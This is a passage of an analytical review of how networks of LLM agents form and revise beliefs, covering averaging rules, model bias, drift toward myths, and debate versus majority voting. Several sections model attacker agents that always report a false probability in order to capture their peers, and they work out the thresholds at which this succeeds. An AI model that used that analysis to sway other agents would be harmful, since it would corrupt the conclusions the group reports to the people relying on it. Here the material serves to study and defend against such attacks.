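But Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse communication helps only in a small range of cases. They repeated the simulations with success rates for the better treatment of between 50.1% and 70%, between 1 and 6,000 trials per round, and between 4 and 100 researchers. The ring beat the fully connected group noticeably only if the group was small, each researcher ran few trials, and the treatments were almost equally good. In easier cases, fewer links just slowed the group down.

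Zollman had set the success rates at 50% and 50.1%. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 patients on the better treatment makes it look like the worse one about 46% of the time. If the better treatment's success rate is 55%, this happens less than once in a thousand batches, so a sparse network has hardly any misleading results to keep from spreading. Many groups of LLM agents are small enough for the effect to occur, but a developer can often have them run more tests rather than share less.

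Another option that follows from the model is to have one agent always test the new treatment and report its results honestly. Evidence then never runs out, and the whole connected group eventually learns which treatment is better. This agent never changes what it tests, but it can be as open to persuasion as the others. LLM agents may need to be assigned this role, since *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLMs did not reliably explore unfamiliar options without help from their instructions. That work used older models, and current ones may explore better.

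Distrust of other agents' results is a worse way to preserve variety. *Ignorance in Social Networks* describes simulations by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which researchers give less credence to results from people whose beliefs differ from their own, and none beyond a certain difference. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the wrong answer, and 50% in a lasting split. These shares depend on the settings, but as in the bounded-confidence model, the split arises because those who reject the better treatment ignore everyone still testing it. *Ignorance in Social Networks* adds that the discounting delays even the groups that reach the truth.

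### A test on LLM agents

In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues tested whether LLMs learn from continuing signals as the theory predicts. Their agents, all copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had to identify a film from three candidates, and the right answer was always *Pulp Fiction*. The private evidence consisted of tags that viewers had given the films, such as "crime" or "violence". The researchers divided these tags among the agents and, in every round, drew one at random from each agent's share.

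The researchers prompted each agent twice per round. They first gave it its previous probabilities for the three films and a new tag, and asked it to update the probabilities. They then showed it the updated probabilities along with those of its neighbours, and asked it to revise again. They ran 15 rounds with a network of 12 agents and another of 23, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results. For the larger network, they made the tags less informative and occasionally supplied one from the wrong film.

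The researchers predicted the agents' beliefs using the log-linear rule, with equal weights for all neighbours. To measure how strongly each tag counted as evidence, they asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, how probable each film was given that tag alone, assuming all three were equally likely beforehand.

The agents' average beliefs followed the predictions closely in both networks and concentrated on the right film. Firsova and colleagues measured the gap between actual and predicted beliefs using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The gap stayed roughly stable over the 15 rounds, so errors did not build up.

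This is encouraging, but the experiment made a good fit likely. The two prompts led the agents through the two steps of the rule, and the agents exchanged only probabilities, not arguments that might have persuaded them. The researchers also did not compare the log-linear rule with the original 2012 rule or any other, so the result does not show which rule describes LLMs best. They took the strength of the evidence from the model's own reading of the tags, so the fit shows that the model is consistent with itself, not that it reads evidence correctly. The model did reach the right answer, but the films were famous and their tags were mostly accurate.

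Other work suggests that LLMs often handle evidence less well. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which LLMs' changes in confidence violated the rules of probability. The paper proposes storing each agent's belief outside the language model. A separate model converts the information an agent receives into a number for how strong the evidence is, and a fixed formula then updates the belief. Developers could then enforce the Bayesian step that the guarantees require, although a biased conversion would still lead to biased beliefs.

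### What a committed agent does to the guarantees

A committed agent, even one that isn't hostile, breaks the first condition of the 2012 theorem because no other agent's opinion can influence it. Jadbabaie and colleagues give an example in which agent 1 sees conclusive proof of the truth in every round but also listens to agent 2, which has no information and never hears agent 1. If agent 2's belief in the truth stays at 0.5 and agent 1 gives that belief 30% of the weight, agent 1's own belief stays at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If agent 1 had ignored agent 2, it would have been certain after one round.

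With weaker evidence, susceptibility can decide whether an agent learns anything. Suppose an agent averages its own updated opinion with that of an attacker that always gives the truth a probability of zero, and let s be the weight on the attacker. Each round multiplies the agent's odds by the strength of the new signal and by at most 1 − s. The odds therefore shrink to zero if the average evidence per signal, d, is less than −ln(1 − s). This happens when s exceeds 0.56 for the medical test that is right 80% of the time, and when s exceeds 0.08 for a test that is right 60% of the time. Below these limits, new evidence stops the attacker from driving the agent's probability for the truth to zero, as it would in a DeGroot network without new signals. But with the better test and an s of 0.3, even an endless run of positive results would still only bring that probability to 0.6.

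The log-linear rule is even more vulnerable. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so an attacker that gives the truth a probability of zero convinces all its readers in one round, and no later evidence can change their minds. Developers can prevent this by limiting how extreme a reported probability may be. If the lowest permitted value is 0.01, an agent with the better test typically ends up favouring the truth as long as it gives the attacker less than about 15% of its weight.

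The truth-seeker theorem fails too, because it requires every agent to give some weight to everyone within its range. Under the equal-weight rule, a truth seeker with a pull of 0.3 that hears one attacker and no one else settles 54% of the way from the truth to the attacker's opinion. Bounded confidence limits the damage here. If ε is 0.2, a truth seeker that starts at the truth ignores any attacker more than 0.2 away, so one attacker can move it at most 0.11 from the truth.

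More time can also move agents further from the truth. *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (Vial and Subramanian, 2019) studies large random networks in which agents estimate a quantity between zero and one, such as a success rate, while a few bots keep reporting that it is zero. In every round, each agent adds a new observation to its tallies of evidence for and against, and averages them with its neighbours' tallies. The bots' tallies grow as fast as anyone's, so accumulated evidence never outweighs them.

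Let 1 − p be roughly the share of bots among the sources an agent reads. If the number of rounds is much smaller than 1/(1 − p), agents learn the true value. If it is much larger, they forget it and their estimates end up near zero. Older evidence has passed through more exchanges, so the bots' reports have replaced more of it. If agents give half their weight to others and one source in a thousand is a bot, their estimate should be about 98% of the true value after 100 rounds, 79% after 1,000 and 20% after 10,000. A developer who expects even a few attackers therefore cannot rely on a longer discussion to bring such a group closer to the truth, even though its agents receive honest evidence in every round.

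## The case that the model's own bias decides the outcome

The arguments so far assume that agents change their opinions only because of what they hear or observe. LLMs may also move on their own toward opinions that their training favours. Drift is the resulting movement in the group's average opinion. If it occurs, a group can end up far from anything its members first thought, and a developer who adjusts the agents' openness or rearranges the network is changing only a minor cause of the outcome.

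### How a small push adds up

Suppose that averaging leaves the group's mean opinion m unchanged, but the agents' bias adds a push u in every round. After T rounds, the mean is

m(T) = m(0) + Tu

until it reaches 0 or 1. With a push of 0.02, a group that starts at 0.30 is at 0.36 after three rounds and at 0.90 after 30. A group that starts at 0.10 also reaches 0.90, ten rounds later. The starting point affects only how long this takes, and a push of 0.02 is easy to miss in any single exchange.

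In practice the push presumably weakens as the group nears the opinion that the model favours. We can instead give every agent a pull of strength c toward a fixed opinion r:

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − c)[wᵢ₁x₁(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)] + cr

If r is 0.90 and c is 1/30, the first push from 0.30 is again 0.02, but the mean after 30 rounds is only 0.68. Given enough time, every agent still reaches 0.90, whatever the weights. The shared bias has the same effect on the group as a committed agent that everybody reads, and neither the network nor the agents' openness to each other can prevent it.

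### How LLMs revise a probability

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Sahil Dhayalkar measured how eight LLMs with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise a probability after receiving one other opinion. Of the 45 claims used, fifteen were true (octopuses have three hearts), fifteen were popular myths (bats are blind), and fifteen had no settled answer.

In each exchange, the conversation history showed the model giving a probability that Dhayalkar had chosen. A message then reported another participant's estimate, and the model gave an updated one. Combining seven first probabilities, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims gives 8,820 exchanges per model. In another 315 per model, the message only asked the model to reconsider, bringing the total across all models to 73,080. Dhayalkar calculated the average answer from the probabilities the model gave to each two-digit number.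 This avoids the random variation that comes from sampling answers.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Updates away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on myths | Large simulated groups and two myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 22% | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 19% | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 8% | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected |
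| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 22% | +0.069 | −0.025 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 13% | +0.102 | −0.015 | Mostly believed |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 24% | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 14% | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 5% | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected |

Drift in this table is the average change in the mean of two agents' opinions when each hears the other. The figures for moves away from the peer include only exchanges where the opinions differed by at least 0.30.

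Under the averaging rule, all the numbers in the middle four columns would be zero if the two agents were equally open. An average always lies between the opinions that go into it, so an agent that moves away from its peer would have to give that peer's opinion a negative weight. The two smallest models drifted upward by about the same amount on true claims and myths, so they were agreeing with claims whether or not they were true. Most of the larger models drifted up on true claims and down on myths. Their bias was partly knowledge, and this drift brings a group closer to the truth.

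The share of updates outside the range overstates the effect of talking to a peer. In a seventh of the exchanges, the two opinions were identical, so almost any change counted as outside the range. The models also changed their answers when the message only asked them to reconsider. If we count only updates that left the range in the opposite direction to that change, the shares fall to between 4% and 38%.

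An agent can also leave the range without being biased. Two ideal agents can both become more confident than either was at the start, as in the dialogue where both said 1/4 and later 3/4. An agent at 0.95 that hears 0.65 and treats it as independent evidence for the claim should move away from its peer, to 0.97. But if 0.5 is the neutral point, this reasoning justifies moving away in at most 2 of the 28 combinations of opinions behind the figures in the third column, and most of the models moved away from their peers more often than that.

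### Groups that came to believe myths

Dhayalkar then put 12 copies of each model in a network and let them exchange probabilities for eight rounds. The 640 groups covered four network shapes and four claims, two of them myths: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that humans use only 10% of their brains. The gap between the highest and lowest probability grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, which never happens under DeGroot averaging. Changing the network moved a group's final belief in the myths by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

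To study larger groups, Dhayalkar turned each model's measured updates into a formula and ran 1,620 simulations per model, each with 10,000 agents that read one random neighbour per round for 30 rounds. The two smallest Qwen models came to believe the myths on every network. Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B did so in 83% and 88% of runs, and belief in the myths ended at 0.73 and 0.79 in their real groups of 12. It ended at 0.14 in Llama's real groups, 0.35 in Gemma 2's and 0.47 in Mistral's, so Mistral barely rejected the myths. Qwen 3B also rejected them, but its real groups ended below 0.5 on the true claim too, because it drifts downward in general. Model size was a poor predictor, since Qwen 7B believed myths that Qwen 3B rejected.

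The results for Qwen 7B and Gemma 3 4B also show the limits of the simple drift formula. Their average drift on myths was slightly negative, yet their groups moved up. A model's average covers 15 myths and every combination of opinions, so its drift on one claim at one level of belief can differ from that average in size and even direction. To predict a group's drift, a developer needs to measure drift on claims close to those the group will discuss.

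The wording of the messages also affected where groups ended up. With neutral messages, simulated Qwen 7B groups ended at 0.76 on average across the four claims. When the same estimates came from a participant who "seemed highly confident", the groups ended at 0.48. In otherwise identical runs, the gap between the highest and lowest final averages under the four wordings ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

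The paper's title is based on the finding that connectivity, measured by an eigenvalue like the λ₂ discussed earlier, explains none of the variation in where large groups end up. This is weaker evidence against averaging than it appears, because such eigenvalues determine how fast a group agrees, not what it agrees on. Also, under DeGroot averaging, a large group in which no agent has much influence ends up near the average of its initial opinions on almost any network. The small effect of those initial opinions in the simulations is stronger evidence against averaging. In a DeGroot group without committed agents, raising the initial average by 0.1 raises the final average by 0.1. In the simulations, the same increase raised the final average by almost nothing for Llama and the two smallest Qwen models, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for four others.

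The comparison of single updates was also uneven. The DeGroot rule's errors were 1.3 to 4.1 times as large as the fitted formula's, but Dhayalkar fixed the rule's weight on the peer at 0.5, while the formula used 49 measured values for each claim and wording. A DeGroot rule with a fitted weight would have done better, though no weight could have reproduced the drift.

### Agreement that depends little on where it started

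Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found a similar split between how fast agents agree and what they agree on. They had 20 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. They instructed each agent to start for, against or neutral, and to give its own view a weight of 80% if it was "self-confident" or 60% if it was "open-minded". A second LLM scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from zero to one.

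The agents usually agreed. Across 315 discussions, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, and their disagreement halved in close to the classical prediction of ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, which is 6.6 rounds when λ₂ is 0.9. But the DeGroot rule failed to predict which opinion they agreed on. Its typical error was 0.32, and it correctly classified the outcome as for, neutral or against 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

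Both results make sense if all agents share a bias. A push that moves everyone by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect how fast they agree. A weak pull toward a fixed opinion affects the speed only slightly. With a pull of 0.02 and a λ₂ of 0.9, disagreement halves in 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6. But the same pull reduces the weight of the initial opinions to 94% after three rounds and to 20% (0.98⁸⁰) after 80, so the bias may hardly matter in a short discussion even if it decides a long one.

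Most of these discussions were a weak test of whether first opinions matter. The researchers drew each agent's starting position at random, so the DeGroot forecasts would nearly all have fallen close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Another 150 discussions, on bitcoin and veganism, were a better test because they began with a large majority on one side. Groups that started mostly against bitcoin tended to stay there, while those that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. These subjects have no known right answer, so the experiment shows that Gemini's bias moved the consensus but not that the consensus was false.

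In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested which mechanisms are needed to predict such discussions. They used small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to simulate networks of 30 social media users posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control. They fitted a rule that predicts each agent's new opinion as a weighted average of its current opinion, its neighbours' average opinion, its assigned first opinion, and a fixed opinion b that all agents share. They also fitted simpler rules that left out some of these sources to see what each contributed.

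Adding the shared opinion b to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule reduced the error in the predicted average by 14% to 88% on discussions not used for fitting. Adding only anchoring to first opinions to the DeGroot rule made almost no difference. The fitted weight on b was between 0.17 and 0.37, while the weight on the first opinion never exceeded 0.04. First opinions' share of the long-run outcome is a/(a + c), where a is the weight on the first opinion and c is the weight on b. This share is between 0% and 12% for the nine pairs of model and topic.

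Neighbours contributed surprisingly little. In most cases, a rule that used only an agent's own opinions and b predicted the average about as well as one that also included neighbours. For Llama on climate change, the error was 1.53 under the DeGroot rule, 0.286 with b included, and 0.297 with b but no neighbours. The agents apparently moved toward similar opinions on their own more than they persuaded each other. Qwen and Gemma usually gave their neighbours more weight than Llama did.

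Part of the apparent bias may come from how Probine and colleagues measured opinions. They scored each post by comparing it with one text that asserted a statement and another that denied it. These scores agreed only moderately with human ratings and were less reliable for sceptical posts. An agent's first score came from its instructions rather than a post, so a difference in style between the two could look like a change of mind. All nine fitted values of b also leaned towards agreement, which might reflect the models' views or a method that tends to score any post on the topic as agreeing. The researchers warn that b may combine several such effects.

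### The evidence for the Friedkin–Johnsen rule

Abedini and colleagues found, by contrast, that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule describes LLM discussions well without any shared bias. They tested six newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B, in groups of four to eight agents, one of them an attacker. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense or about which software tool suits a request. Each reported a probability for every option, first alone and then in ten rounds of discussion. The agents were not told about the rule, and the researchers fitted it to the reported probabilities afterwards.

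The fitted rule accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in opinions (R² of 0.851 to 0.982). When the researchers fitted it only to the first opinions and the first seven rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in rounds eight to ten. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 235B gave some of the best fits, and the smallest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the worst. The rule could not have fitted so well if strong drift had regularly carried the agents outside the range of their first opinions.

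But a high R² is easier to get for opinions than for changes in opinion. The errors reported for Gemini 3 Flash imply that the opinions had a variance of roughly 0.11. If opinions typically changed by 0.05 from one round to the next, predicting no change would give an R² of 1 − 0.05²/0.11, or about 0.98. Abedini and colleagues note that their discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so the last rounds were probably the easiest to predict. The fit over the whole discussion is more impressive, because the attacker often moved the others a long way from where they began.

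### Hidden anchors

Pokharel and Dantu scored their rules on changes in opinion, which is a harder test. They suspected that an agent's pull might be toward an opinion it never stated. In their ring of three agents, where agent i reads only agent j, the rule is

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α[xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − xᵢ(k)]

Here α is the pull of the neighbour's opinion and βᵢ is the pull of a hidden anchor bᵢ. If βᵢ is zero, the update rule is DeGroot averaging, and if bᵢ equals the agent's first opinion, it is a form of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Suppose all three agents give a diagnosis a probability of 0.60, and each has a hidden anchor at 0.95 with a pull of 0.34, which is typical of the fitted values. They move to 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five. Under either classical rule they would stay at 0.60. In one real discussion, Llama agents that began with nearly identical opinions raised their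 probability of COVID from 0.60 to 0.93.

The researchers fitted each rule to two of three discussions of the same case and used it to predict the changes in the third. The table shows the average R² over ten cases. A negative value means the rule predicted worse than the average change would have.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Discussions that left the initial range by more than 0.10 |
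|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

Only Llama's behavior clearly required a hidden anchor to explain it. The pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three models, but Llama's anchors lay far outside the range of its first opinions, while the other two models' anchors lay close to theirs. Llama's agents grew more confident, but its groups reached the right diagnosis less often than the other models' groups did.

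These results come from only ten cases, and five rounds are too few to locate an agent's anchor precisely. The classical rules explained only about an eighth of the variation in opinion changes even for gpt-oss-20b, where they did best. This is compatible with the high R² that Abedini and colleagues report for the larger gpt-oss-120b, because a rule can predict opinions well without being much use for predicting how they will change next.

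### Misreadings that accumulate

Drift can also arise when agents have no views on the subject but consistently misread one another. Hafsa Akbar and colleagues make this visible with the external belief store of *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*. An LLM turns the speaker's stored belief into a comment, and another call to the same LLM rates how strongly the comment supports one side. With e for that rating, each listener's belief x changes as follows:

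new x = x + η(e − x) + ρ[x(0) − x]

The weights η and ρ depend on the agent's prior strength κ, which expresses how much evidence its first opinion is worth. A higher κ makes η smaller and ρ larger, so the agent moves less toward each comment and more toward its first opinion. Evidence from comments fades by 30% with each new comment, but the first opinion does not fade.

The researchers ran groups of 20 agents that discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway, a question no model should have had a strong opinion on. The agents' true average was 0.50. With κ at 0.1, so that agents accepted almost everything they heard, all groups reached near-consensus, but at different values: 0.50 for GPT-5.4, 0.44 for GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 for Llama 4 Scout.

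Records of what each speaker believed and what listeners inferred explain the difference. The two GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, and these errors largely cancelled. Llama's comments came across as more opposed to the railway than the speakers were. Claude's comments exaggerated mainly the opposing side, so listeners took a belief of 0.35 to be 0.24. The experiment can't show whether the distortion arose in writing the comments or in reading them.

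Open agents are so vulnerable because the weaker their anchoring, the further a constant push moves them. In a group with anchoring a and a push of u per round, the average settles at m(0) + u/a, where the pull of the first opinions balances the push. If agents in this experiment read every comment as lower by a small amount δ, the push per comment is −ηδ and ρ replaces a. The group's average therefore falls by ηδ/ρ, or δ/(0.3κ).

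| Prior strength κ | Lasting pull of an agent's first opinion (φ) | Shift caused by a misreading of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.002 |

At the lowest prior strength, the group amplifies a misreading about 33 times. Akbar and colleagues found that stronger priors absorbed the distortion. When they placed stubborn camps with a κ of 16 at the extremes and agents with a κ of 1 between them, the final opinions matched the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99, without any fitting. The update formula makes a close match likely, so the match is not evidence that LLMs follow the rule on their own. The result does show that anchoring protects a group against drift from misreading as well as against attackers. Anchoring doesn't protect the group if the first opinions already reflect the bias.

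### Thresholds in yes-or-no answers

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) measures what share of an LLM's peers must disagree before it changes a yes-or-no answer. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told the model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question about green energy, vaccination or responsible AI, and what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The chance that it switched stayed low under slight disagreement, rose steeply as disagreement grew, and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash usually needed about 70% of its peers to disagree before its chance of switching reached 50%, but GPT-4o mini needed only 40% to 50% of them.

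Averaging can also produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose an agent counts yes as 1 and no as 0, gives weight w to its own answer and 1 − w to its peers' average, and answers yes if the result is above 0.5 and no if it is below. It switches when the share of dissenting peers exceeds 0.5/(1 − w). If w is 0.3, this threshold is 71%, about where Gemini switched, and random variation between answers would smooth the sharp step into an S. But no value of w gives a threshold below 50%, so unbiased averaging cannot explain all of GPT-4o mini's behaviour.

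Unbiased averaging also can't explain why the threshold depended on the direction of the change. When the questions on green energy asked about attitudes, Gemini switched from yes to no at 63% disagreement but from no to yes only at 93%. For questions about values, it switched from yes to no at 85% and from no to yes at 63%. This asymmetry is another form of model bias, and it depends on how the question is phrased.

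With such thresholds, a group's outcome can depend on its network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert simulated 100 Gemini agents on ten networks, asking whether the financial benefits of green energy made them feel positive about it. Agents switched from yes to no at 55% disagreement, but from no to yes only at 95%. When 80% of the agents started with no, every network reached consensus within about five rounds. When 80% started with yes, a lattice, in which agents see only their nearest neighbours, reached consensus in all ten runs. A fully connected network never did, because agents that said no saw about 80% disagreement, too little to change their answer, and agents that said yes saw only about 20%. The bias therefore determined which majorities could win over everyone, and when most agents started with yes, the network determined whether they did.

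### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in ways that account for much of the conflict. The most important may be whether agents formed their own first opinions.

| Study | First opinions | Measure of opinion | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Agents' own, except the attacker's | Probabilities the agents reported | Friedkin–Johnsen rule fits well |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Agents' own | Probabilities the agents reported | One model in three needs a hidden anchor |
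| *Network Topology Does Not Matter* | Assigned | Probabilities of the possible answers | Drift decides the outcome |
| Yazici and colleagues | Assigned | Scores from another LLM | Averaging predicts speed, not location |
| Probine and colleagues | Assigned | Similarity to reference texts | Shared bias matters most |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Assigned | Yes or no | Thresholds that depend on direction |

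An agent that answers alone before a discussion already expresses its bias in that answer, so its first opinion is close to the one its training pulls it toward. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule can then describe the pull as anchoring to that first opinion. Abedini and colleagues define the belief that anchors an agent broadly enough to include bias from its training. If a researcher instead assigns an opinion of 0.2 to an agent that would have said 0.8, the agent's return to its own view looks like drift. Llama 3.1 70B is the exception, because its agents moved well beyond opinions they had formed themselves.

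In most practical systems, agents form their own first opinions, so they may drift less than agents in the experiments that assigned opinions. But the model's bias can still decide the outcome before the agents communicate. If copies of one model all start near 0.8 because of their training, and the truth is 0, they share an error that no choice of weights can remove. The sceptics can therefore be right that the choice of model matters more than the network, even where the Friedkin–Johnsen rule fits perfectly.

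Differences between models explain less. The strongest evidence for drift comes from small or older models, while Abedini and colleagues tested newer and mostly larger ones. Llama models drifted or had hidden anchors in three of the studies, and none of the six models in the Friedkin–Johnsen fits was a Llama. But size alone doesn't remove drift, since the largest model that Pokharel and Dantu tested had the clearest hidden anchors. Results also differed within the Qwen3 family. Explaining the 8-billion-parameter version's posts on contested topics required a shared bias, while the 235-billion-parameter version's answers to multiple-choice questions fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Those two experiments differed in model size, task and assigned opinions, so they cannot show which of these caused the different results.

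A better test would run the same models on the same questions, once with their own first opinions and once with assigned ones, and compare how well each rule predicts changes in opinion. It should also include agents that reconsider alone, as Batra and colleagues did.

Nearly all these results concern groups in which every agent is a copy of the same model. Susceptibility matters again when models with different biases work together. Suppose training pulls agent 1 toward 0.9 and agent 2 toward 0.3, each with a strength of 0.2. The rest of each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the two current opinions, and its susceptibility is the weight it gives the other agent's. If both have a susceptibility of 0.5, they settle at 0.66 and 0.54. If agent 1's susceptibility is only 0.1 and agent 2's stays at 0.5, they settle at 0.83 and 0.65, so the group's average rises from 0.60 to 0.74. No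 level of susceptibility removes either bias, but it determines how much each bias affects the group's average.

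## Does discussion beat a vote taken beforehand?

A developer with several agents can have them discuss a question or take a vote on their first answers. Voting takes less computation, and it uses the answers the agents gave before they influenced one another. Discussion is worth the extra computation only if the group is right more often afterwards than the vote would have been.

### What a vote can achieve

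The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such agents, it is right 98% of the time.

With more than two options, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes. Suppose each of five agents picks the right one of four options 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. The most common answer is then right 51% of the time, with ties settled at random. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that this figure approaches 100% as the group grows, provided each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other.

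Shared errors limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose that on a fifth of questions all the agents give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The vote's accuracy then cannot exceed 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%, however many agents take part. The limit is lower still if some questions mislead most agents, as in the last column of the table, where each agent is right 75% of the time on 70% of questions but only 25% of the time on the other 30%.

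| Number of agents | Independent errors | One shared draw on a fifth of questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| 25 | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92% | 70% |

In both cases with shared errors, the correlation between two agents' correctness is about 0.2, so the formula that Batra and colleagues use gives about 2.1 independent voters for three agents. Yet a large vote reaches 92% accuracy in one case and 70% in the other. Discussion can help most on misleading questions, because adding voters there only makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

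### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

The idea that LLM agents could do better by debating comes largely from Yilun Du and colleagues, who in 2023 had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes from taking a vote among several answers, and that debate itself adds nothing on average.

In the model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. In each round, every agent picks its answer at random, with probability equal to its belief in that answer. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching tally for each.

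Suppose five identical agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, which gives them a belief of 0.6 in the right answer. On average, three of the five answers they read will be right, which brings each tally to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. If four are right, the belief rises to 0.7, and if two are, it falls to 0.5. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the gains and losses cancel, so the expected belief stays at 0.6 however long the debate lasts. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

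In this model, a vote taken after one round of debate is slightly less accurate than one taken before it, at 66.7% compared with 68.3%. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but all five now hold the same tallies and tend to be right or wrong together. If the agents are more persuadable, with starting tallies of only 0.6 and 0.4, the vote's accuracy falls to 64.6%.

If the agents instead all adopt the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but the vote's accuracy doesn't change. We therefore can't conclude that a discussion beats a vote taken beforehand just because individual agents become more accurate during it.

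### Which assumptions matter

The martingale result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another, but not in general for agents in a ring or a row. In a ring of agents with equal totals, the agents' expected gains and losses cancel out, so the group's average belief still does not change in expectation.

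Unequal persuadability does change the expected average belief. The larger the total of an agent's tallies, the less a few new answers change its belief. Suppose agent 1 has tallies of 8 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, while agents 2 and 3 each have 1 and 1. The average belief in the right answer starts at 0.6. After one round, the expected beliefs are about 0.75, 0.56 and 0.56, and their average is 0.62. The group moves towards the truth because its most accurate agent is also its least persuadable, which is consistent with the argument for matching persuadability to accuracy.

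Stated confidence can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer rises on average if confidence correlates with correctness and agents give more weight to confident answers. But a program could weight votes by confidence without any discussion, so this result supports using confidence more than it supports debate.

The martingale result's most doubtful assumption is that agents merely count answers. When Batra and colleagues separated the reasoning in a message from the answer it supported, the reasoning swayed two of their models more than the answer did. If agents find sound reasoning more convincing than unsound reasoning, debate favours the truth and the martingale result no longer applies. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents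 treat one another's responses as evidence about an underlying concept and can, under certain conditions, beat a majority vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training can also make debate favour the truth, but a model's own bias can equally make it favour false claims. Neither the martingale result nor the rival theory can settle which way real agents lean.

### What happened when agents debated

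Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements of which response is more helpful and harmless. The table shows average accuracy after two, three and five rounds of debate.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
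| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 73.8%, 71.1%, 70.5% | 69.3%, 67.9%, 67.6% |
| Debate on a sparse network | 73.3%, 72.2%, 71.6% | 69.9%, 67.9%, 67.5% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5%, 66.1%, 66.7% | 60.9%, 60.5%, 56.7% |

The vote had the higher average score in every comparison, but with Qwen, after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' responses, debate trailed only because of arithmetic and school mathematics. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other five sets, debate was about one point ahead. A 512-token limit on responses may explain part of the loss, since it could have cut some answers off.

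How researchers extract the final answers can reverse the result. With an earlier extraction program, the same Qwen model scored 75% on school mathematics with debate and 67% with a vote. When Choi and colleagues required a fixed format for final answers, debate scored 89% and the vote 94%.

They also checked whether the agents' average accuracy stays level from round to round, as the theory predicts. From the first round of debate to the fifth, Qwen's accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of the seven sets. It fell by almost five points on arithmetic and school mathematics and by nine on formal logic, which looks more like harm than no effect. The largest change is missing from these figures because they start after the first round. A Qwen agent answering alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but after the first round of debate the average agent got only 54% right.

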